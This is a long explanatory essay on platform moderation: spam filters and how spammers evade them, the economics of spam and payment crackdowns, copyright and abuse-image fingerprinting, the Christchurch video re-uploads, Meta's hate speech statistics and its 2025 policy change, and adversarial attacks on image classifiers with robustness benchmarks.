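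The penalty for blocking legitimate mail also affected how much spam was missed. The formula p* = B/(B + H) gives an enforcement threshold of 85% for a 10-point penalty and 99.8% for a 1,000-point penalty. (B is 11 and 1,001, respectively, and H is 2, because a wrong decision also loses Classifier the point it would have earned for a correct one.) Raising the threshold from 85% to 99.8% increased the number of missed spam messages from 94 to 165 when no spam was disguised.

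The spammers in the experiment disguised their messages to beat the old filter and did not know about the new one, so the new filter's recovery is less impressive than it looks. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, called it unrealistic to assume that spammers don't know about the new filter, or that they know everything about the filter they are attacking. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, later proposed a version in which the defender has to guess the attacker's payoffs.

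When Dalvi and colleagues let the game between spammers and the filter continue, it never settled. Once spammers overused a word, the filter stopped counting it as a sign of legitimate mail, so they dropped it. After the word disappeared from spam, the filter began counting it as one again, and spammers went back to using it.

### Last month's mail

Retraining works the same way in the toy example. After users report the padded advertisements, the provider adds them to its examples of spam. The nine words now appear about as often in spam as in legitimate mail, so each counts for 0 instead of −0.5. The advertisement scores +4.0 again, and the spammer has to find nine new words.

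Retraining can also make the filter block legitimate mail. Suppose a real pharmacy's message scores +1.0 on its other words and used to pass because four of the nine innocent words brought it down to −1.0. After retraining, those four words no longer lower the score, so the message scores +1.0 and the filter blocks it. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which padded spam biased the filter towards calling messages spam, which raised its false positive rate.

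Lowd and Meek measured both the attack and the recovery on mail that Hotmail users had labelled. They compared a simple word-counting filter with a more sophisticated one. Both wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, though part of that 10% came from users' labelling mistakes. On ordinary mail, the sophisticated filter missed 31% fewer spam messages. Lowd and Meek then sent each filter a few thousand test messages to learn which words it treated as signs of legitimate mail, and added those words to spam. The simple filter then blocked 63% less spam than before, and the sophisticated filter blocked 99.8% less. Choosing the filter that was more accurate on ordinary mail would therefore have meant choosing the one that was easier to defeat.

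After retraining on padded spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the spammers in this test kept using the same word lists. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assume "(and hope!)" that providers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

A spam filter's accuracy on last month's mail tends to overstate its accuracy on next month's, because spammers change their messages to get past it. If a filter catches 98% of last month's spam, and spammers then disguise 30% of their messages well enough that half of those get through, the filter will catch only about 84%.

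### Making senders answer for their mail

Retraining needs a steady supply of correct labels, and users provide them. Graham proposed a second delete button for spam, which is now a standard feature. Because spammers send nearly the same message to many people, the first few reports can protect everyone who has not yet received it. According to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024), one of Google's language models blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day. But attackers can target these reports. Researchers made one filter useless by controlling 1% of the messages it learned from.

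Providers also judge the sender, which is harder for a spammer to disguise than the wording. Email was designed so that anyone could write any address in the "From" line, and three later standards make forgery harder:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, list the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check against a key the domain's owner has published.
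- DMARC requires the domain that passed one of these checks to match the one the reader sees, and lets its owner ask other providers to reject mail that fails.

None of this proves that a sender is honest, since a spammer can register a domain and set up all three correctly. Like an advertiser's identity check, authentication lets the provider link a bad record to a particular sender. The provider can then track complaints about each domain and server and block those with a poor reputation.

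Since February 2024, Google has applied stricter rules to anyone who sends at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Gmail Statistics (2026)*. Leave Me Alone, a company that sells inbox-cleaning software, lists as main requirements that bulk senders authenticate their mail and let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. Google also advises them to keep complaints below 0.1% of messages and never to reach 0.3%, which is 15 complaints for someone sending 5,000 messages. The rules also burden honest businesses, which can get that many complaints for a dull newsletter.

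### One sale in twelve million messages

Spammers make so little from each message that even small extra costs matter. In 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked home computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its messages to lead to a copy of Storm's online pharmacy. The copy recorded attempts to buy but took no money.

Over 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million of these pharmacy messages. Receiving servers accepted only about a quarter of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages sent. The attempted purchases came to $2,731.88, just under $8 per million messages sent.

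Hiring someone to send spam cost nearly $80 per million messages at the time, ten times what the messages earned. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably selling the drugs themselves and paying little to send each message. They estimated that the whole network could earn about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam if it sent that spam continuously. The estimate rests on 28 attempted purchases and a single campaign, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

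A spammer who earns $8 per million messages needs about 200 domains to send a million messages a day while keeping each domain below Google's 5,000-message limit. If the domains cost 50 cents each and providers learn to block them within a day, the spammer spends $100 to earn $8. Spammers can avoid this expense by sending from hijacked accounts with good reputations, but they have to steal or buy those accounts.

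### Three banks

Most spam of this kind asked people to pay by card, so sellers needed a bank to accept card payments for them. Researchers bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. They found that three banks handled payments for the goods advertised in more than 95% of the spam they studied, as *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) recalled. A seller could replace a blocked domain in minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank could take weeks, and the old one might keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it had held back against future disputes.

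Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the sellers' accounts at these banks would not end spam, since much of it sells nothing directly. But soon afterwards, companies whose products were being counterfeited began trying to get such accounts closed. They bought fakes to identify the seller's bank, then complained to Visa or MasterCard. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the card network would warn the bank, which had to investigate and either contest the complaint or stop the sales. If it did neither, it faced escalating fines.

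McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales organisations and their banks over two years. The complaints devastated online sales of counterfeit software paid for by card. One seller told its advertisers in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for another bank. Illegal pharmacies suffered less, which McCoy and colleagues attribute partly to less careful enforcement. Some still closed, while others turned to riskier ways of taking payment and completed fewer orders.

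The email providers could not have done this alone, however good their engineers were, because it required brand owners willing to make test purchases and card networks able to fine banks. A critic who saw only the spam in an inbox might have blamed the email provider for a problem that Visa was better placed to reduce.

### How good is Gmail's filter?

Google's page *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, malware and phishing (messages that impersonate someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money). It also says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, which is nearly 14.4 billion a day. Graham was therefore wrong to expect that good filters would stop spammers from sending, though he was closer to right about what people would see in their inboxes.

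In 2015, Google said that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox. *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam* (Van Allen, 2015) reported this, but its headline gave the share of spam blocked, which is a different measure. If someone gets 20 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages a day, a filter that blocks 99.9% of the spam leaves an inbox that is 0.5% spam. To get that share below 0.1%, the filter would have to block 99.98% of the spam.

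By 2019 Google was claiming to block 99.9% of spam, according to Firstpost (2019), and it repeated the figure in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, a December 2024 post that put Gmail's users at more than 2.5 billion. If 14.4 billion blocked messages a day are 99.9% of the total, about 14 million get through, or roughly one per user every six months. Many Gmail users would be surprised that the figure is so low. Dormant accounts lower the average, Google may not count unwanted marketing as spam, and it can count only the missed spam that it later finds.

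Outsiders can check parts of the claim by sending known spam to test accounts. The researchers who infiltrated Storm did this in 2008 and found that only about 7 in every 100,000 of its pharmacy messages reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. That is good independent evidence that large providers could stop one big, conspicuous campaign. But outsiders can't calculate the overall rate, because only Google can see the full range of mail Gmail receives.

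Google also said in the December 2024 post that users had reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. As with Meta's count of user reports, people may have reported a smaller share of the scams they received. The drop is still somewhat encouraging, because Google said email traffic had surged over the same period.

### Targeted and AI-written messages

Much of the defence against bulk spam depends on volume. A criminal who writes to one company's accountant, pretending to be a supplier with new bank details, sends too few messages to trigger the bulk-sender rules or attract many complaints. The message may contain no unusual words, and it passes every authentication check if the criminal sends it from the supplier's hacked account.

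The economics also differ. If a criminal takes $20,000 from one target in every 10,000, each message earns $2 on average. That is about 250,000 times as much as Storm's messages earned, so a cost that would ruin a pill seller hardly matters to this criminal.

The work involved used to limit such attacks, because someone had to learn who the supplier was and write a believable message. Language models can now do much of that work and can word every message differently, so a filter can't rely on spotting copies or a spammer's limited vocabulary. Criminals can now send targeted messages to many more people. This is probably a greater danger than AI-written bulk spam, because better wording does not improve a bulk sender's reputation or provide a bank account.

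Attackers already vary what they send. Google says that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. Its public success rate of 99.9% is little evidence of how well Gmail blocks targeted phishing, because the figure combines phishing with ordinary spam. If one bad message in 10,000 were a targeted attack, Gmail could miss every targeted attack and still block 99.99% of bad messages. The figure has also stayed the same since 2019, while attackers and filters have both changed a great deal, so it is a poor guide to whether AI has made the problem worse.

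### When raising costs would work elsewhere

Spam defences worked largely by raising the sender's cost per sale. Filters alone did this imperfectly, because spammers could make up for blocked messages by sending more at almost no cost. Trusted domains and banks willing to process spammers' payments were harder to replace, and spammers earned too little per message to keep paying for new ones.

Another firm could do the same if its opponents also depend on high volume and small margins. Sellers of fake reviews and fake followers probably do, but investment scammers do not, because a single victim may lose enough to pay for hundreds of new accounts. A firm facing these scammers would have to make each attempt far more expensive or close their accounts much sooner.

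Spam filtering is also easier because mistakes are easy to correct. Email providers can put a doubtful message in a spam folder, where its owner can still find it, though Graham noticed that people stop looking there once a filter becomes very good. A shop that wrongly loses its advertising account has no similar safeguard. Providers also earn nothing from the spammers they block, so they have little reason to tolerate them.

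Meta has a harder task than email providers in one respect, because a fraudster who can afford to buy advertisements is making far more per message than Storm did. But Meta also has more control, because every advertiser on Facebook has opened an account with it and given it a way to collect payment, while an email provider has to accept mail from strangers on servers it doesn't run.

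## Copyright matching, hate speech and the Christchurch video

Spam filters catch copies easily, because once one user reports a message, the filter can identify every other message with the same text. Video platforms do something similar for copyright. YouTube can recognise a well-known song in a new upload before anyone has watched it. Critics ask why companies with this skill leave extremist videos and hateful posts online for months.

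Some critics argue from a company's size alone. Jonathan Greenblatt heads the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism. He cited Meta's $200 billion of revenue and asked whether "they don't have enough people to take off content" that harms users, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. The argument from copyright matching is better, because finding copyrighted material and finding harmful content both involve searching the same uploads for something forbidden. But copyright matching is a much narrower task, because it only checks whether an upload contains part of a file the platform already has.

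### Matching known files

YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, starts with a file from the rights holder, such as a song uploaded by a record company, along with data on who owns it. YouTube's software reduces the song to a fingerprint, a list of numbers that describes its sound, and compares every new upload with the fingerprints on file. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on the video. The record company decides whether to block such videos, track their audience or collect their advertising income.

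PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid, does the same for known images of child sexual abuse. It shrinks a picture to a standard size, removes the colour, divides it into squares and records how the brightness changes in each. Child-protection organisations keep these fingerprints for images their staff have confirmed as abuse, so a platform can recognise a copy without storing the picture.

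A fingerprint has to match copies that differ slightly from the original. Suppose it records the brightness of four squares, and the original picture has the values 120, 40, 200 and 90. A compressed copy has 118, 43, 199 and 91, so the differences add up to 7. A photo of the picture on a screen, taken at an angle, has 85, 70, 150 and 60, so the differences add up to 145. If the software accepts a total difference of up to 20, it catches the compressed copy and misses the photo. Raising the limit to 150 would catch both, but with only four numbers, many unrelated pictures would match too. Real fingerprints use far more numbers, which makes accidental matches rarer, but engineers still have to choose a limit.

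Within that limit, the method works extremely well. Van der Sar (2026) reported in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* that claims had risen by 14% in a year. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The share of wrong claims may be higher, because many uploaders won't bother to dispute a claim on a holiday video. Those who do dispute a claim usually win. A match proves that a video contains a song, but the software can't determine whether the use is legal, as it may be in a review or parody.

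YouTube also gets a great deal of help from rights holders. In 2022 it said that more than 9,000 partners, such as film studios, had access to Content ID, and that it expected each to have a dedicated team with expert knowledge. These partners supply the reference files, correct the ownership data and answer disputes because they earn money from the results. Still, a single bad reference file can produce thousands of false claims, and US prosecutors charged two men with taking millions of dollars by posing as rights holders, as TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* described. Nobody owns the rights to hate speech, so no industry has a financial reason to do the same work to help detect it.

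People who upload pirated films do try to evade copyright matching by flipping the picture or speeding up the sound. But each change makes the film less pleasant to watch, and viewers have legal alternatives. Content ID was also a deliberate investment that cost YouTube hundreds of millions of dollars. A critic can fairly ask what the same money would have achieved against extremism, though it would not have provided the reference files.

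### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook Live. Video fingerprinting could not detect the live broadcast, because the footage was new and there was no earlier copy to match.

Facebook also had AI systems that looked for violence in new videos, but the Christchurch video did not trigger them. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, gave two reasons in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The systems needed many thousands of examples to learn from, and videos like this one are rare. They also had to distinguish a real shooting from video game footage, and if they flagged thousands of game videos, reviewers might miss the real attack.

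The second reason is weaker than it sounds. If people made 2 million live broadcasts a day and a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would raise 2,000 false alarms a day. Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers, so checking those broadcasts quickly would be expensive but possible. It would be harder to build a detector that recognised an attack with so few false alarms, given the shortage of examples.

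Facebook was therefore relying on users to report the broadcast. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, and none of them reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook gave recently ended broadcasts a fast review only if someone reported them for suicide, and this user had chosen another category, so the report went through a slower procedure. Closing this gap in Facebook's rules took no new technology. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, after about 4,000 views.

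By then it was too late to contain the video, because someone on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site before Facebook knew about it. Facebook now had a reference file and could match uploads against it, as YouTube does with songs. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these during upload, before anyone could see them, and took down about 300,000 after people had posted them.

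Many of those 300,000 got through because they no longer looked enough like the original to match it. Some of the attacker's supporters edited the video repeatedly to defeat the matching. Many other people altered it by accident when they filmed a television or recorded their own screen. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) explained that screen recordings were harder to detect, so the company began matching the soundtrack as well. It eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Someone who wants to spread proof of a massacre hardly cares about bad picture quality, which would ruin a pirated film.

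Facebook blocked 80% of the 1.5 million copies at upload, but that total includes only the copies it found. If another 500,000 stayed up unnoticed, Facebook blocked 60% of the total. Some did stay up, because the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* described copies that were still on the site a year later. In a statement from the Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook’s Much-Touted Improvements to Remove Extremist Content Fail*, Farid, the co-creator of PhotoDNA, said the company "did nothing until law enforcement alerted" it and then struggled to stop the re-uploads. The first part is a fair description, but nobody has shown that a detector available in 2019 would have caught the broadcast. His complaint about the re-uploads is stronger, since Facebook said it was good at stopping them.

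Facebook shared its fingerprints of the 800 versions with other members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group, according to ITPro's *Facebook offers insight into how the NZ shooter video spread* (2019). When one company finds an edited version and adds it to a shared database, the others can recognize it too, so the person who edited it has to edit the video again. Rosen also said the members were testing a way to share links to terrorist material, which would have covered the copy on the file-sharing site. Later that year the forum adopted a procedure for alerting members while an attack was still unfolding. Sharing doesn't help companies catch the first broadcast, and it doesn't reach sites outside the group.

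Facebook refused to add a delay to live video, arguing that it had far too many broadcasts to check and that a delay would slow user reports. Instead, Good Morning America reported, it began suspending people from Facebook Live after a first serious violation, for periods such as 30 days. This policy only stops an attacker who has already broken a serious rule, but Facebook can apply it without recognising anything in a live video.

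### A rule that people disagree about

At Christchurch, fingerprinting failed completely on new material and some of the time on altered material. But once a person looked at the video, the decision was simple, because Facebook had banned every clip, including those shared to condemn the attack.

Hate speech is usually new, since people write their own insults, and posters can alter it with misspellings and code words. A third obstacle is that people who read the same post disagree about whether it breaks the rule. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok comments, notes that annotators of German hate speech often disagree even when they have detailed guidelines. Hostility towards a group is especially hard to separate from criticism of a policy, such as one on immigration. In 2026 Meta left up a deepfake video of a British local politician, and the Oversight Board,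 which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled that it was hate speech against refugees (*AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026)).

More computing power can help with the first two obstacles, but it can't settle the third. A detector learns from human labels, so if people disagree about those labels, some of them will consider any answer it gives wrong. Only a decision about the rule can settle the third obstacle, and people who disagree with that decision will still call the results mistakes.

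### 94% and less than 5%

In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found. The following year Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents in which Facebook's researchers estimated that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of the hate speech Facebook found and the second is a share of all hate speech on the platform.

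Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* calls the first number the "proactive rate", the share of removed posts that Facebook found before any user reported them, so it excludes hate speech that nobody removed. Suppose users write 100,000 hateful posts. Facebook removes 4,000 of them, 3,760 found by its software and 240 reported by users. The hateful posts together receive 5 million of the platform's 10 billion views.

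| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 3,760 of 4,000 removed posts | 94% |
| Share of hate speech removed | 4,000 of 100,000 hateful posts | 4% |
| Prevalence | 5 million of 10 billion views | 0.05% |

If Facebook ignored all 240 user reports, it would remove less hate speech and its proactive rate would rise to 100%. The rate shows how much of the work software does compared with users, but it does not measure how much hate speech remains. Journalists still misread it. By October 2021 it had reached 97%, and Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* said that AI removes more than 97% of hateful or dangerous content.

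Facebook employees estimated that the posts their AI removed accounted for 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech and 0.6% of the views of violence and incitement, according to Geek News Central's *Facebook Still Has A Problem With Hate Speech* (2021). Other accounts described the 3% to 5% as a share of all hate speech. The share of posts would equal the share of views only if removed posts got as many views, on average, as the rest.

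Rosen replied that prevalence was the better measure. He put it at 5 views in every 10,000, about half the level three quarters earlier, PhoneArena reported. When Facebook's software classed a post as possible but not certain hate speech, Facebook showed it to fewer people, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021). Halving the audience of every hateful post in the example would halve prevalence, even if Facebook removed none of them. Facebook was therefore doing more against hate speech than "less than 5%" implies, but much less than most people took "94%" to mean.

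Prevalence comes closest to measuring harm, but as an average it can hide harm concentrated on a few people. At the average rate, someone who sees 200 posts a day would see a hateful one about every ten days. A person targeted by a hostile group may see dozens in an evening and barely affect the average. Prevalence also depends on Meta's definition of hate speech, so the company can lower it by narrowing the definition.

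### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would stop using automated systems to look for every kind of violation. The systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe harms such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would mostly wait for user reports. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said scanning for everything had caused "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta also narrowed its definition of hateful conduct that month.

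Meta's own estimate supported the complaint about mistakes. In December 2024 the company was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two out of every ten removals were wrong, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It then switched off the systems that made the most errors, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. Meta said this halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March, and by August it claimed a fall of more than 75% (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, 2025).

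As with PayPal's false alarms, a company can halve its mistakes by halving its removals, without becoming more accurate. SMEX, a digital rights group, made this objection, and Meta's removal figures support it. Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many hateful posts Meta left up for each mistake it avoided. Suppose 20% of the 7.4 million removals were mistakes, the top of Meta's range, and none of the 3.4 million were. Meta then avoided about 1.5 million mistakes and left up about 2.5 million hateful posts that it would previously have removed, or 1.7 per mistake avoided. If 10% of the earlier removals were mistakes, the ratio is 4.4. Both ratios are too low if Meta still made some mistakes in 2025, and too high if the narrower rule or a fall in hate speech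 explains some of the drop. A ratio of this size is not outrageous for ordinary speech, because many people would rather read two or three nasty posts than have a legitimate opinion deleted. This tradeoff is much easier to defend than the 95% certainty Meta requires before banning a suspected scam advertiser, where a missed case costs someone their savings.

Meta's later reports show less improvement in accuracy than the fall in mistakes suggests. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts worldwide precision in mid-2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about 8% or 9% of removals were wrong, only slightly better than the lower end of the 2024 estimate. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta instead said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This again changes the denominator, from removals to all posts. For example, if Meta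 removes 1% of all posts and 9% of those removals are wrong, it has wrongly removed 0.09% of all posts.

According to Meta, the amount of harmful content people saw hardly changed. In early 2025 the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026 the prevalence of violent and graphic content was 0.20–0.21%, about three times the level before the change. Meta blamed real-world events for the latest increase. It had also changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples and announced that it would use AI in the measurement, so the figures from 2024 and 2026 may not be comparable.

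Outside studies found much larger increases, but in narrower sets of comments. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, studied nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Violent threats quadrupled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), and abusive comments tripled, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). The ADL studied 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress in early 2025 and found nearly five times as much antisemitic harassment.

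The policy is unlikely to be the only cause. A new president took office in the same month, and Meta began showing people more political content, which probably brought politicians more comments of every kind. Meta questioned CCDH's conclusions and said its own data showed a stable prevalence of hate speech throughout 2025, according to Ynet News' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Overall prevalence could well have been stable, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook.

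Many of the comments CCDH had highlighted disappeared shortly before it published, after reporters had sent Meta examples. Meta seems to have agreed that these comments broke its rules once somebody pointed them out. These comments, at least, had stayed up because nobody at Meta had looked.

The Nexus Project, which studies antisemitism, tested Instagram with new accounts in 2026. *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how one account's feed consisted almost entirely of antisemitic videos after less than an hour of watching them. Without a similar test from 2024, this can't show that the new policy was responsible. It does show that Instagram's recommendation software grouped antisemitic videos accurately enough to fill a feed with them. The software grouped them because the same people watch them. This is useful for deciding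 what a reviewer should look at first, but it doesn't establish that any particular video breaks a rule.

Better AI is also changing what Meta can do. The company credits large language models with closing gaps that let nudity through, and the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will still write the policies. As the models improve, Meta will find it harder to blame its software for hate speech that stays up, and more of the argument will be about what those policies permit.

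### Masnick's impossibility theorem

Companies' defenders often cite *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019), in which Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argued that content moderation at scale "is impossible to do well". The people whose posts a platform removes will nearly always object. Moderation decisions are matters of judgement and need context that a platform can't gather for every post. Even a tiny error rate produces a huge number of errors. If Facebook receives 350 million photos a day and gets 99.9% of them right, it still makes 350,000 mistakes a day, and a journalist can easily find a few.

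To support the point about judgement, he asked everyone at a conference of moderation specialists to decide eight cases, and they were not unanimous on any of them. Unanimity is a very demanding test, though. If 100 people each have a 95% chance of choosing the usual answer, all of them will choose it less than 1% of the time. The organisers also presumably picked cases that were worth discussing.

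Masnick is right that no policy will please everyone and that a platform will always make embarrassing mistakes. But his argument applies equally to a platform that makes 350,000 mistakes a day and to one that makes 35 million. He says that companies can do better, and that he is objecting to politicians and journalists who expect the impossible. People who quote the title to defend a particular company's record are using it to support a claim he did not make.

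### How much better could a platform do?

The best estimate of how much hate speech stays online comes from Twitter. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) took nearly every public tweet from one day in September 2022 and had native speakers label 540,000 of them in eight languages, using Twitter's own definition of hate speech. Five months after the tweets were posted, about 80% of the hateful ones were still online. Elon Musk bought the company in that period, but the old team stayed for roughly the first month and had not promptly removed even the most obvious violent hate.

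The researchers then tested whether software could have done the job alone and found that it could not. Every detector either missed much of the hate speech or flagged a lot of legitimate speech, often because it classified swearing as hate speech. GPT-5.1, a language model from late 2025, had the same problem when the researchers gave it no examples to learn from.

The detectors were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In a million tweets, about 2,900 (0.29%) would be hateful, and the 32,000 with the highest scores would include about 1,450 of them. Deleting all 32,000 would remove 21 acceptable tweets for every hateful one, which no platform could defend. But reviewers can read 32,000 tweets, starting with the ones that are spreading fastest.

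Tonneau and colleagues simulated this arrangement with the number of moderators the company had reported. It prevented about a quarter of exposure to hate speech, which they estimated from early likes, replies and shares. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of annual revenue, or $66 million at Twitter's 2021 sales. Doing the same in all eight languages would have cost 7.9%, or around $400 million. They conclude that persistent hate speech "reflects resource allocation, not technical limits".

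That is persuasive for English but too strong as a general conclusion. Twitter lost money in 2021, so $400 million would be a large expense for it. British law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, but few companies expect to pay the maximum. German law already threatened fines over hate speech, yet Twitter removed no more of it in German than in other languages. The simulation also used tweets from people who had no reason to avoid these detectors. Once reviewers began removing most hateful tweets within minutes, some posters would switch to code words, and the cost would rise. However, the researchers assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use, so their cost estimates are probably too high.

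Twitter did act against scams and adult content. A scam tweet was 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than a neutral one, and an adult tweet 17 points more likely, while a hateful tweet was only slightly more likely to disappear. Scammers may be easier to catch because they behave alike and post in bulk, so Twitter's priorities may not explain the whole difference. Disagreement about the rule does not explain it well either, because moderators who left up doubtful cases would still have removed clear ones more often. Tonneau and colleagues found no sign of this, either for tweets whose labels the annotators agreed on or for those that threatened violence, although there were too few of these tweets to rule out a modest difference.

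## Image classifiers and Go programs under attack

The simulation of better moderation on Twitter used tweets whose writers were not trying to fool a detector. Other computer scientists have measured what happens when someone tries to fool a program, using small photographs and the game of Go. Their experiments separate inability from unwillingness better than any company's record can, because everyone agrees on the right answers, nobody earns money from the failures, and the people who build the defences want them to work.

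### Typical inputs and worst-case inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, which give the red, green and blue levels of its pixels. The attacker may change each number by up to 8 (written 8/255), so a level of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

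Let x be a photograph, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the alteration. The loss L is a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. Ordinary training looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss over typical photographs:

minimise E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Training against attacks looks for the lowest average loss when each photograph comes with the worst alteration allowed:

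minimise E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], where δ changes no number by more than 8/255

The second goal is far more demanding. A photograph has about 17^3,072 allowed alterations, counting only whole steps, and the classifier fails on that photograph if any of them makes it choose the wrong label.

Small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer because there are so many of them to add up. Suppose a simple classifier rescales the 3,072 numbers to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by either +0.01 or −0.01, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. A photograph of a cat scores +0.5. Moving every number by 8/255 in a random direction typically changes the total by about 0.02, so the answer is still "cat". But someone who knows the multipliers can move each number by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the total, which reduces it by 0.96 and changes the answer.

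Neural networks are more complicated than this, and researchers still disagree about why they are so fragile. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). They generated images that a network confidently classed as cats, and found that these varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of cats vary in only 10 to 20. The images the network classes as cats fill so much of the space of possible images that almost any photograph, even one of a dog, is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had narrower categories, which fits the explanation but is only a correlation.

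### From 0% to 74%

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which engineers alter the training photographs to fool the network as it learns and teach it the correct labels for the altered versions. Each training step then takes about nine times as much computation. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) runs a standard set of four attacks against published defences and ranks the results. The table shows an undefended network and the best entry from each of four years.

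| Network | Correct on ordinary photographs | Correct on attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Best of 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best of 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 record still ranked first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026). Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names another network as the most robust, at 75.28%, but RobustBench ranks that network second because an attack tailored to its defence lowers the figure to 73.10%. All such figures are upper limits, since someone may find a better attack. Progress may have slowed partly because many researchers have moved on to language models.

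Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. Bunzel compared 186 of them with undefended networks and found that the robust CIFAR-10 networks were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended one, which gets 99.5% right. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, because the average gap was only 7.6 points when the undefended networks had the same or a similar design. About half of Bunzel's design matches across all the benchmarks are approximate.

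Whether the defence is worth the lost accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose a firm can choose between the 2024 record-holder and the best undefended network, which gets 99.5% of ordinary photographs right and (presumably) no attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust network is better only when more than about 7% of photographs are attacks. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, that threshold falls to 0.08%. Leaving a classifier undefended may therefore be reasonable if attacks are rare and do little harm.

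### A billion times more computing

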